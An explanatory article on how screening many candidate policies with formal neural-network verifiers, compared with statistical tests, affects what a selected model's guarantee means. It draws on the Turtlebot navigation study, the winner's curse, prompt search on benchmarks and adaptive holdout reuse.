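# Selection effects when candidate models are screened by a formal verifier

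## What a formal verifier proves, and why selection might matter

Formal verification of a neural network attempts to prove that the network's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only a sample of them. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a sample can fall short because the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on many inputs may still go wrong on others.

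Much of this work concerns policies, which are trained models that map what a system observes to the action it takes. For example, a robot's policy might take distance readings from its sensors and output "turn left". Training is partly random because the network's weights start at random values and the training inputs arrive in a random order. Amir, Maayan and colleagues observe in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) that two runs with the same architecture and data therefore typically produce somewhat different decision rules. A developer who runs the training fifty times has fifty candidates to choose from, called the candidate pool.

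Verification usually comes after training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) says developers tend to wait until learning is complete because verification takes a lot of computation. The developer then runs the verifier on each finished candidate, discards those that fail and deploys one of the survivors, without changing any of the models. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) object to the effort this takes, because many policies violate their safety constraints and developers must train a new policy from scratch and verify again "until a candidate happens to pass". Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used the same routine to choose among robot policies whose success rates were all so high that they gave no reason to prefer one to another.

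When a developer picks the best of many models by test score, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality, because luck helped it win. Whether the same problem affects a policy chosen because it passed a formal verifier depends on what a pass consists of. With enough attempts, it may seem that some policy was bound to pass, and a pass after many failures would look like a fluke. Passes can be rare. On CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, König and colleagues could not verify any of their policies with near-maximal reward as safe for the full 200 steps. For one of those policies, the proof covered only 27 steps.

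### Properties and verdicts

A property is a precise statement about a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. Liu and colleagues write it as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses a network that takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, relative speeds) and outputs one of five advisories, from strong turns to "clear of conflict". In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) cite the third of the properties written by the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software, which is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Before a verifier can use this property, somebody has to turn "directly ahead" and "moving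 towards" into numerical ranges for the five measurements. X is then the box of all inputs inside those ranges.

A formal verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a set X. It returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that no input in X violates the property. "Violated" means that the verifier found an input in X that does, and it returns this counterexample so that anyone can check it by running the network. "Undecided" means that the verifier could establish neither.

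Papers use different terms for these verdicts, and one pair, "SAT" and "UNSAT", is easy to read backwards. Many verifiers check the negation of the property, which is that some input in X produces a bad output. They return SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists, which means the network violates the property, and UNSAT if none exists, which means the property holds. Amir and colleagues, in the navigation paper, illustrate this with a toy network and the property that its output is always below 7. The verifier's query is therefore an output of 7 or more, and it returns SAT with the input (0, 2), for which the network outputs 22.

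### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

A formal verifier computes with ranges instead of single numbers, because no program can run a network on every point of a box of inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition. The method breaks the network into a chain of elementary steps (multiply, add, apply a nonlinear function) and derives bounds for each step that hold over the whole input set. The nonlinear function is very often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

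Suppose a network has a single neuron, y = ReLU(x1 − x2), and we want to prove that y = 0 whenever x1 is in [0, 1] and x2 is in [2, 3]. Let z = x1 − x2. It is largest when x1 is as large as possible and x2 is as small as possible, so z ≤ 1 − 2 = −1. It is smallest when x1 is as small as possible and x2 is as large as possible, so z ≥ 0 − 3 = −3. Every permitted input therefore gives a z in [−3, −1], and since ReLU outputs zero for negative numbers, y = 0. These two subtractions give a complete proof for all permitted inputs without evaluating the network at any of them.

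The example is easy because the range of z stays on one side of zero. A range wholly above zero is also easy, because ReLU then passes z through unchanged. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose range straddles zero, so they are active for some inputs in X and inactive for others. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so f(x) ≤ 1 for all x in [−1, 1]. Calculating with ranges does not prove this. Each term lies in [0, 1], so the calculation only shows that the sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but loose, because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which never happens.

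Splitting the input set fixes this. On [−1, 0], the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. On [0, 1], the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. Since f(x) ≤ 1 on both halves and together they cover X, the property holds.

Modern verifiers can prove more than plain ranges allow before they have to split. α,β-CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Over a range from ℓ (below zero) to u (above zero), the upper line is u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), which rises from 0 at z = ℓ to u at z = u. In the example, the upper lines for the two terms are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1 because x cancels, so the proof needs no split. The lines preserve the two terms' dependence on the same x, which the ranges had lost.

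In a network of realistic size, even these bounds are often too loose, so the verifier also has to split the problem into smaller pieces. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the program keeps a list of unsettled regions. It takes a region from the list, computes bounds over it, and drops the region if the bounds establish the property; otherwise it cuts the region in two and puts both halves back. The property is proved when the list is empty. The program also searches for counterexamples along the way, and finding one disproves the property. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a second kind of split, which leaves the inputs alone and treats an unstable neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) proves that splitting on neurons eventually settles every such question about a ReLU network, but N unstable neurons can produce 2^N cases, which is more than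 10^15 for N = 50. In practice, verifiers run under a time limit, and the verdict is "undecided" if time runs out, whether or not the property holds.

### Soundness, completeness and the argument about selection

A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. (Definitions of completeness vary a little: Liu and colleagues also require that a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and that its "violated" verdicts are correct.)

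Bounding without splitting is sound but incomplete. The bounds always contain the network's true outputs, so if everything inside the bounds is acceptable, every output of the network is too. If something inside them is unacceptable, the network may still never produce it. The verifier in *VESPA* has the same limitation. König and colleagues state that a "safe" verdict is always a proof, while an "unsafe" one may be inaccurate. In the terms used here, an "unsafe" verdict without a confirmed counterexample amounts to "undecided". The policies with near-maximal reward in their CartPole result lacked a proof for 200 steps, but some of them may therefore have been safe.

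If a verifier is incomplete, a developer who screens models with it may discard a good one because the verifier could not finish. If it is unsound, a model that passes is no longer guaranteed to have the property being checked. The competition's scoring rules reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for an undecided instance, and lost 150 points for an incorrect result.

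Now take the suspicious case again, the policy that passed after many others had failed. Fix a property P. Soundness is then the following statement:

For every model M, if the verifier returns "proved" for M, then M has P.

The statement holds "for every model", so it also holds for a model selected from many candidates. Suppose a developer trains k candidates and picks one of them, M\*, by any rule, such as taking the first to pass or the one with the best test score among those that passed. Since the verifier returned "proved" for M\*, M\* has P. This reasoning doesn't depend on k or on the selection rule. M\* would still have P if the developer had trained a million candidates, or had chosen M\* in bad faith, hoping it would fail.

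The same argument fails for a statistical test, which guarantees only that each bad model, fixed in advance, has at most some small probability α of passing. A developer who tries many bad models therefore creates many chances for one to pass. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate this effect for a related problem, in which a controller proposes actions and a safety gate admits or rejects each one while the system is running. Suppose that every proposal is unsafe, that the gate admits each one with probability α = 0.05, independently of the rest, and that the controller retries after each rejection. The chance that the gate admits an unsafe action within k attempts is 1 − (1 − α)^k, which is 40 per cent for 10 attempts and 92 per cent for 50.

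Wan and colleagues' remedy is to control the error for the whole admitted set at once. They prove that the highest probability of an unsafe choice by any selector, even one that knows the system's true state, equals the probability that the admitted set contains something unsafe. Their result concerns actions at run time, but the same reasoning applies to a pool of finished models. If the verifier is sound, every model that passes has P, so the corresponding probability is zero, and no selection rule, however biased, can pick a passing model that lacks P.

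Selection still has effects that the proof doesn't cover. The survivors may be an unusual group that differs from the discarded models in ways that have nothing to do with P. If the developer chose a survivor partly for its test score and also reports that score, the score is as open to selection bias as it would be without the proof.

### What the argument assumes

The argument's logic is hard to fault, but whether it applies to a deployed model depends on four conditions, which the practical cases test.

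Both the verifier's method and the program that actually ran have to be sound, because a bug in the program can let bad models through.

The verdict has to be "proved", not merely "no violation found". The two are easy to confuse because both leave the developer with a model and no counterexample. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a search for violations is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee of correctness when it finds none, whereas a proof covers all executions. A developer who screens by such a search therefore has no guarantee that covers every model, and faces the same problems as with testing.

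The deployed model has to be the one the verifier checked. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers work on a copy of the network translated into a standard exchange format, and that verification often assumes real numbers where the original network uses floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary computers. The competition's organisers had to handle this mismatch when they checked counterexamples very close to a property's boundary. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact-arithmetic network but not for the deployed network.

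Finally, the property has to capture what the developer wanted. The ACAS Xu engineers wanted aircraft not to collide, but the verifier checks a property about five numbers and a single advisory. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses how wide this gap can be for policies in particular. The most mature tools check one decision at a time, but a policy's actions change the situations it meets next, and a policy that is robust at every step can still end in an unsafe state because small errors add up over a long run. If the other conditions hold, a developer who screens a large pool for the one-step property is certain to get a model that has it, but may learn nothing about whether the aircraft will collide.

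## 780 robot navigation policies, of which two passed

Amir and colleagues screened a large pool of navigation policies this way for a real robot, the Turtlebot 3. This small wheeled machine, which many robotics groups use, had to reach a target without a map. It received the angle and distance to the target, along with readings from seven lidar beams. Each beam used a laser to measure the distance to the nearest object, up to one metre away. The beams were 30° apart and covered the half-circle in front of the robot.

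These nine numbers are the policy's whole input. They pass through two layers of 16 ReLU neurons each, and the network outputs one number for each action: move forward, turn left on the spot, or turn right on the spot. The robot takes the action with the highest number. Corsi (2023), who co-wrote the study, explains in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work had used 64 hidden neurons, and that the team settled on 32 because the smaller networks were about as accurate and quicker to verify. The need for verification therefore shaped the candidate pool before anyone had checked a policy.

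The team trained the policies in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. At each step the robot earned three times the decrease in its distance from the target, minus a time penalty of 0.001. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for colliding. The team used three training algorithms. DDQN (double deep Q-network) learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, while Reinforce adjusts the policy directly towards actions that preceded high reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also adjusts the policy directly, but uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect.

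The team trained each algorithm with 52 random seeds, which fix a run's random choices. From each run they took five checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different stages of training. This gave 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in all. Before verification, the team had kept only policies that succeeded in at least 96 per cent of training episodes. Corsi adds that none of the selected policies collided with anything in an empirical evaluation.

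### The six properties

Three of the properties concern collisions on the next step. In the simplest, the front beam reads a distance so short that a step forward would hit the obstacle, all the other beams read enough free space for a turn, and the robot has not yet reached the target. These conditions define the input set X, and the property is that the robot does not move forward. In the other two, the short reading comes from the beam 30° to the left or right of the front one, where the robot is wide enough to hit an obstacle if it moves forward.

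A policy that always turned left would satisfy all three properties but never reach the target. The developers also wanted the robot to reach its target eventually, but they could not state this as a property without a map of the arena, so they required only that the robot never get stuck turning on the spot. The remaining three properties each exclude one way of getting stuck: alternating between left and right, turning left forever, and turning right forever.

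A finite check can show that a robot will loop for ever because the policy is deterministic. If the robot returns to an earlier configuration with the same readings, it will repeat what it did before. In an alternating loop, the robot returns to its starting position after two turns. In a full circle, it does so after twelve, since each turn is 30°. The verifier therefore has to look for two or twelve consecutive decisions without a step forward.

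To check several decisions at once, the verifier needs copies of the network joined into one larger network, as Corsi describes. The connections between copies must encode how the readings after an action depend on the readings before it, and for most robots this relation is too complicated for the verifier to handle exactly. It is much simpler for the Turtlebot because the angle between neighboring beams equals the angle of each turn. When the robot turns on the spot among stationary objects, six of the seven readings are old ones shifted by one beam, and only one is new.

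Checking for loops requires larger queries than checking for collisions: a collision query involves 32 ReLU neurons, an alternating loop 64 and a full circle 384. Each neuron has two cases, so in the worst case a verifier must consider about 4 billion combinations for the collision query and more than 10^115 for the full circle.

Amir and colleagues counted a wrong choice as a violation only when the policy preferred it by more than a set margin. In a collision query, "forward" had to beat the alternatives by more than 4.821 for PPO policies. For loops, they divided the margin by the number of steps. Suppose a PPO policy faces an obstacle and outputs 7 for "forward", 4 for "left" and 3 for "right". The robot moves forward and hits the obstacle, but the query does not register a violation, because the lead is only 3. If the outputs are log-odds, as they usually are in PPO, "forward" has to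 be about 124 times as probable as either turn before the choice counts.

### The verdicts

Checking six properties on each of 780 policies required 4,680 queries. The verifier found that 752 policies violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six. The remaining two were both trained with PPO. These counts are conservative because a policy that chose a wrong action by less than the margin did not count as a violator.

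The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 for each algorithm, that violated each property.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating left and right | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
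| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

The reward may partly explain why loops are so common. A robot loses 0.001 for each step it spends turning, so it loses as much in a thousand turns as in one collision (though it also forgoes the reward for arriving). The difference between left and right is harder to explain. Only 5 Reinforce policies could get stuck turning left, while 120 could get stuck turning right. There is no obvious reason for the task to favour either side, and a success rate of 96 per cent or more did not reveal the difference.

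The inputs that cause violations must be uncommon in ordinary runs, since the selected policies never collided in the empirical evaluation. But when Amir and colleagues ran policies on the physical robot, those that the verifier had marked as poor did show unwanted behaviour, so the violations are not just artefacts of the encoding.

About 9.6 per cent of the queries timed out, so "passed" might mean that the verifier proved all six properties for the two policies, or only that it refuted none.

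All 2,340 collision queries finished, with 2,126 violations and 214 proofs, so any policy without a collision violation has proofs for all three of its collision queries. The queries about alternating turns also finished, with at most one exception. The time-outs were in the queries about full circles, where the published counts leave 451 without a verdict, enough to account for the whole 9.6 per cent that timed out. Among the PPO policies, 36 left-circle queries and 32 right-circle queries were undecided.

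Amir and colleagues do not state whether the two survivors were among these. Of the 234 PPO policies with no left-circle violation, 198 had a proof, as did 198 of the 230 with no right-circle violation. If the survivors were typical and their four full-circle verdicts were independent, the chance that all four were proofs would be only about one half. So it is safe to say that both survivors have proofs for the three collision properties, and that the verifier found no loop in either. Amir and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so someone else could rerun the four queries with more time.

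### What a survivor's proof covers

The collision proofs cover every reading in X. If one of the three beams near the front detects an obstacle within reach, and the others detect room to turn, the policy will never prefer "forward" by more than the margin, whatever the distances and the target's position. This holds in any arena, even one quite unlike the simulator, because the property depends only on the readings. A success rate, by contrast, depends on the arenas where it was measured. As the argument from soundness showed, the failure of the other 778 policies does not affect the proofs.

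For this robot, a one-step proof comes close to ruling out collisions several steps ahead. The Turtlebot turns on the spot, so any collision with a stationary object happens during a single step forward. If X contained every situation in which a step forward hits something, the one-step property would exclude collisions over any number of steps.

X is much smaller than that. It allows only one close reading at a time, so it excludes corners and narrow gaps, where two or three beams read short distances together. A surviving policy could drive into a corner through several safe steps and reach a situation for which nobody has proved anything. Objects can also sit between the beams. At a distance of half a metre, neighbouring beams are about 26 cm apart, so a table leg fits easily between them. The network then receives no information about the leg, so no property of its inputs and outputs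 can account for it. The argument fails altogether for moving obstacles, because a person can step in front of the robot after the sensors have taken their readings, or walk into it while it turns.

The loop properties are also narrow. A policy that endlessly alternated two left turns with two right turns would violate none of them, nor would one that kept circling a pillar.

Because of the margin, the theorem shows only that the robot will not move forward into the obstacle with a lead above 4.821. In everyday terms, "proved" would suggest that it will not do so at all. I think this gap is the most serious limit of the result, because it applies inside X, where the proof is supposed to help.

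 Nothing in the published counts shows how many of the 214 collision proofs would survive if the margin were zero.

The two survivors also differed in how much clear space they needed before moving forward, which none of the six properties captures. One needed 0.42 m and the other 0.88 m. The sensors see only one metre, so the second robot moves forward only when almost everything in view ahead of it is clear, and it would be a poor choice for a cluttered room. Cautious policies are more likely to satisfy the collision properties because they move forward less often and so have fewer chances to hit something. The loop properties and the 96 per cent filter select against such caution, but evidently not strongly enough to make the survivors alike.

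Corsi offers some evidence from ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, on how much such properties tell a developer about actual collisions. He took six networks that had all reached the maximum reward and measured how much of the input region violated two simple rules, one of which was never to turn left when an intruder is close on the left. He then estimated collisions on a separate set of dangerous encounters. The network that violated the rules on about half of the region collided in 14.21 per cent of encounters, and the one that violated them on about 5 per cent collided in 0.72 per cent. The properties measured something that the reward had missed. But another network, which satisfied all 15 original ACAS properties, still collided in 0.56 per cent of encounters.

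### What passing one property says about another

A developer who can verify only some of the properties will want to know whether passing one makes passing the others more likely. Amir and colleagues did not calculate this, but their counts are enough for a partial answer.

Proofs of the three collision properties were strongly correlated. Of the 260 PPO policies, 64 had a proof for an obstacle on the left, 63 for one ahead and 53 for one on the right. If the three were independent, about 3 policies would have all three proofs (260 × 64/260 × 63/260 × 53/260), but 24 did. For Reinforce the counts were 5, 6 and 8, so independence would make even one policy with all three very unlikely, but there were 4. No DDQN policy had all three. Some policies may have learned a general habit of not driving at nearby obstacles, which would explain the overlap.

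Of the 28 policies with no collision violation, 26 violated a loop property. These were all 4 of the Reinforce policies and 22 of the 24 PPO policies (92 per cent).

To judge this figure we need the rate in the whole pool, but we can get only a range from the counts, because they do not show how many policies violated more than one loop property. All 260 DDQN policies violated at least one, as did between 145 and 260 of the Reinforce policies. For PPO the number is at least 214, the number with an alternating loop, and at most 258, since the two policies that passed had no loop violation. So between 82 and 99 per cent of all PPO policies violated a loop property, compared with 92 per cent of the collision-free ones. Selecting the policies proved collision-free therefore changed the rate of loop violations by at most ten percentage points, and we cannot tell from the counts in which direction.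 Even at the lowest possible rate for the pool, a random draw of 24 PPO policies would contain two or fewer without a loop violation about one time in six.

Screening for one property can also indirectly change how often another is violated, by changing which algorithms remain in the pool. The original pool was one third DDQN, one third Reinforce and one third PPO, but 24 of the 28 collision-free policies came from PPO. In the whole pool, 26 per cent of policies violated the right-circle property. If the collision-free policies resembled others from the same algorithm, about 16 per cent of them would violate it, because PPO policies seldom get stuck turning right. A developer might attribute the drop to the collision proofs, when it would have come from discarding nearly all of the Reinforce policies.

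These calculations treat the policies as independent, which somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. The 780 policies are five checkpoints from each of 156 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run have a lot in common.

### Checkpoints that lost a property

However, when Amir and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same seed, they found runs in which an earlier policy satisfied a property and a later one violated it, even though the success rate stayed high.

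An earlier experiment suggests how this can happen. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, trained Turtlebot policies with five random seeds and tracked the share of the input region on which two safety properties held. Early in training the share was high because the robot hardly moved. It later rose and fell roughly in step with the success rate. Around epoch 25,000, long after the robot had learned to solve the task, the share dropped because the policies had begun to find shorter paths, which run closer to obstacles.

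This is a reason to put several checkpoints of each run into the pool, not only the last. It also means that a proof for one checkpoint does not carry over to the next, so a developer who trains a verified policy any further has to verify it again.

One could instead run the verifier during training and stop at the first policy that passes. Corsi considers this but prefers to screen saved policies afterwards, because each check would interrupt training. The guarantee is the same either way. Corsi's recommended procedure ends with another round of ordinary tests on the policies that passed, to find the one that performs best.

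### A cheaper screen

Formal verification is slow, so a developer with 780 policies may be tempted to use a faster method, usually a gradient-based search for violations. The search starts from some input in X and calculates which small change to the readings would most increase the lead of "forward" over the turns. It makes that change while staying inside X, then repeats. If the lead becomes large enough, the search has found a counterexample, which is as valid as one from a formal verifier.

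Amir and colleagues tried such a search on the collision properties. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations, or 67 per cent.

The search would have been a very poor screen, even though it found two thirds of the violations. Of the 2,340 combinations of a policy and a collision property, it would have passed the 919 for which it found no counterexample. The property held in only 214 of those, so the other 705 passes, or 77 per cent, would have been false. Good policies were so rare in this pool that the violations the search missed outnumbered the combinations in which the property held.

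Requiring a policy to pass on all three properties would help, because the search had three chances to catch most violators. If it missed each violation independently with the same probability, roughly 40 violating policies would pass along with the 28 good ones. The real number is probably higher, because a search that gets stuck on a policy once is likely to get stuck on it again.

If the gradient search finds no violation, the policy is still unproven, because the search follows a path through X and doesn't rule out violations in the rest of X. The search can end at a point where every small change reduces the lead, even though a violation exists elsewhere.

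Sampling has a similar weakness, which Corsi and colleagues measured in the 2020 experiment. Their faster method estimates a network's range of outputs from a few sample inputs, whereas a formal tool calculates bounds. In one test the true range was about 0.0091 wide. Before splitting the input region, the formal tool Neurify gave bounds 11 wide, which were correct but too loose to be useful. Sampling 20 points gave a width of 0.0063, which was much closer but too narrow, so an unsafe output in the part left out would be missed. Corsi and colleagues therefore offer their method as a way to compare policies, not as a proof.

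### What verifiers of policies can handle in 2026

The Turtlebot study dates from 2022, and verifiers have improved since. According to the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, developers can now check single decisions with standard tools and without modelling the environment. On benchmarks with small policies for tasks such as CartPole and landing a spacecraft, bound-based tools such as α,β-CROWN handle large numbers of queries better than exact solvers. Corsi's thesis uses Marabou, an exact solver. A current tool might well resolve some of the full-circle queries that timed out in 2022.

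Properties that span many steps remain hard to verify. The verifier has to track the policy and its environment together, and the set of possible situations grows quickly. The field also lacks standard benchmarks for comparing methods. Checking the Turtlebot for loops was feasible because a robot that turns on the spot has simple dynamics.

The survey also lists kinds of policy for which verification is still an open problem. A recurrent policy carries memory from step to step, so a verifier must determine which memory states can arise. When several robots cooperate, each has its own observations and memory, and the number of joint situations grows rapidly. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, use operations that are not piecewise linear, as many verifiers require, and they respond to histories of varying length. A developer could not screen 780 policies of any of these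 kinds simply by repeating the Turtlebot procedure with a newer tool.

Discarding the other 778 policies may not have been sensible. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, point out that a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a policy with one small unsafe region from a policy that is unsafe almost everywhere. They instead map the unsafe regions and keep the policy. While the robot runs, a second controller checks each action and alters those that would take the robot into an unsafe region or too close to an obstacle. In their experiments, which included a Turtlebot 3, the corrected policies committed no safety violations.

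An exact map of the unsafe inputs takes longer to compute than a single verdict. On one aircraft benchmark in the survey, the exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered 91 per cent of the unsafe inputs in 13 seconds. Marzari, Trotti and their co-authors use a probabilistic map, so their robot keeps a policy that the 2022 screen would have rejected, but its safety depends on a map that is correct only with high confidence.

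## Choosing by test results: how trying many candidates weakens a statistical guarantee

Suppose a policy fails in 1 per cent of episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task, and its developer will deploy only a policy that completes 300 test episodes without a failure. The probability that this policy passes is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. For a single policy the test is fairly strict, since a policy this bad would fail it about 19 times in 20.

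Suppose the developer trains 100 policies that each fail in 1 per cent of episodes, and tests each one on a separate set of 300 episodes. Each policy has a 0.049 chance of passing, so the chance that all of them fail the test is (1 − 0.049)^100, or 0.7 per cent. At least one policy therefore passes with probability 99.3 per cent, and on average about five do. The developer deploys one of these, which will still fail in about 1 per cent of episodes even though it completed all 300 test episodes without a failure.

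Each of the 100 tests worked as intended. But the 4.9 per cent figure applies when the developer picks a policy before testing it, and this developer used the test results to pick one. A sound formal verifier does not have this weakness because it never passes a policy that violates the property.

The chance that a survivor is bad depends on the pool, so 4.9 per cent does not measure that either. If 10 of the 100 policies never fail and the other 90 fail in 1 per cent of episodes, all 10 good policies pass along with about 4.4 bad ones, so about 31 per cent of the survivors are bad. If all 100 are bad, every survivor is bad under the same test. Developers rarely know which kind of pool they have. The Turtlebot policies, for example, looked safe until the verifier checked them.

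### The best of many scores

Ranking candidates by score has the same effect as passing or failing them. A test score is the policy's true quality plus some luck, and the highest of many scores usually belongs to a policy that had good luck. If 100 policies each succeed in exactly 90 per cent of episodes, and each is tested on 300 episodes, the standard error of each score is about 1.7 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore scores about 94 per cent although it is no better than the other 99, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse.

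Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, writes the bias as an inequality. Let Δ̂(c) be the improvement that candidate c shows over the current model on the validation data, which is the data used for choosing. Then

E[max Δ̂(c)] ≥ max E[Δ̂(c)],

where both maxima run over the candidates. The left side is the improvement that a developer who reports the winner's score will report on average. The right side is the true improvement of the best candidate, which the winner may not even be. The gap can grow with the number of candidates. It is small when one candidate is far ahead of the rest, because luck then seldom decides the winner.

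A developer with few candidates and plenty of data can often ignore the bias. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, find that it becomes a problem when many models compete, as when a statistician chooses which input variables a model should use. Twenty variables allow more than a million combinations. They also find that choosing by the best score can lead to a model that predicts much worse than the best available, so the bias can affect the choice of model as well as its reported score.

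Developers can now easily produce many candidates with language models, because a new prompt requires no training. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the practice of using benchmark questions to search for a good prompt, then reporting the best prompt's score on questions that helped to choose it. They tested eleven open-weight models with two search methods on the mathematics and law questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On average, the best score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

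That range overstates the effect of luck, because the reference value is a nearly equal-weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the winning prompt may really be better than the average one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix luck with real differences in quality. Another method in the same tables gives a cleaner comparison. It picks the best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten such splits. The best score exceeded that average by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method.

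A difference of that size matters when the improvement is also small. The model GLM-4 answered 25.5 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly with its default prompt. In one of the searches, the best prompt scored 25.7 per cent, but the split method gave 24.5 per cent. A developer who relied on the best score would have replaced the default prompt with one that was probably worse.

### When earlier results shape later candidates

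In the examples so far, all the candidates existed before anyone saw a result. Developers more often test a model, look at its score, change something and train again. Later candidates then depend on the test data, even if the developer never trains on it. Statisticians call this adaptive use of the data, and it can cause far larger errors than choosing among candidates fixed in advance.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives two rates at which the error in test scores grows with the number of models tested. If k models are chosen independently of the n test examples, all k scores lie within about √(log k / n) of their true values. If the choice is adaptive, meaning that it depends on earlier test results, the error can reach about √(k/n). Ignoring constants, testing 100 models on 10,000 examples gives an error of about 2 percentage points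 with independent choice and up to 10 with adaptive choice. With 1,000 models, the error is under 3 points with independent choice and up to about 32 with adaptive choice.

The first rate contains a logarithm because large errors become rare exponentially fast as n grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one fixed model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times this bound. Increasing n by an amount proportional to log k cancels the factor k.

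*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) derives the adaptive bound by counting the models that a developer could have trained. A model tested on n examples can get anything from 0 to n of them right, so it has n + 1 possible scores. The developer may react to each score with a different second model, and to each of the second model's scores with a different third. After k rounds this tree contains up to (n + 1)^k models. The test data affect which path the developer takes through the tree but not which models are in it, so the first rate, √(log k/n), applies to all the models at once. Replacing k with (n + 1)^k gives √(k log(n + 1)/n), where k is no longer inside the logarithm.

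Hardt and Recht also show that a simple procedure can come close to this bound. When each example has two possible answers, the procedure generates k models that guess at random, keeps those that score above 50 per cent on the test set, and has them vote on each example. With 10,000 examples, each kept model is right on about 50.4 per cent of them by luck. If 500 of 1,000 models are kept, the vote combines these small advantages and scores about 57 per cent on the test set. It scores 50 per cent on new data, because the models are still guessing at random.

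*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that a common procedure can make a classifier with no predictive power appear to perform better than chance. The experiment used 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. Half of the examples were used for training, and the other half were the holdout set, which a developer keeps aside for testing. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, then checked each one on the holdout half. The analyst kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in both halves and exceeded a threshold in both. From these, the analyst combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier, which had a measured accuracy of over 63 per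 cent on the same holdout set that had been used to select its attributes.

Checking attributes against the holdout set caused the error, because the check let through attributes that correlated with the holdout labels by chance. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, since it would also have used the same data to check the attributes and to score the final classifier.

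Their remedy, a program called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the training and holdout averages agree to within a threshold, Thresholdout returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they disagree, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. The analyst therefore learns very little about the holdout set except when the two averages disagree. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points, the threshold Dwork and colleagues had set. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

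### Why benchmarks have lasted longer than the theory predicts

Popular benchmarks have remained useful after years of reuse, which suggests that the worst case is not typical. Researchers have tested thousands of image classifiers on the same few test sets, and most knew the earlier scores. Hardt and Recht describe new test sets that were built for two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by the original procedures. Every model scored substantially lower on the new images. But the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, including recent models, whose developers had the most time to adapt to the old set. On CIFAR-10, the better models' scores also dropped less. Adaptation would have produced the opposite pattern, so most of the drop probably comes from differences between the old and new images, a kind of error that fresh data does not remove.

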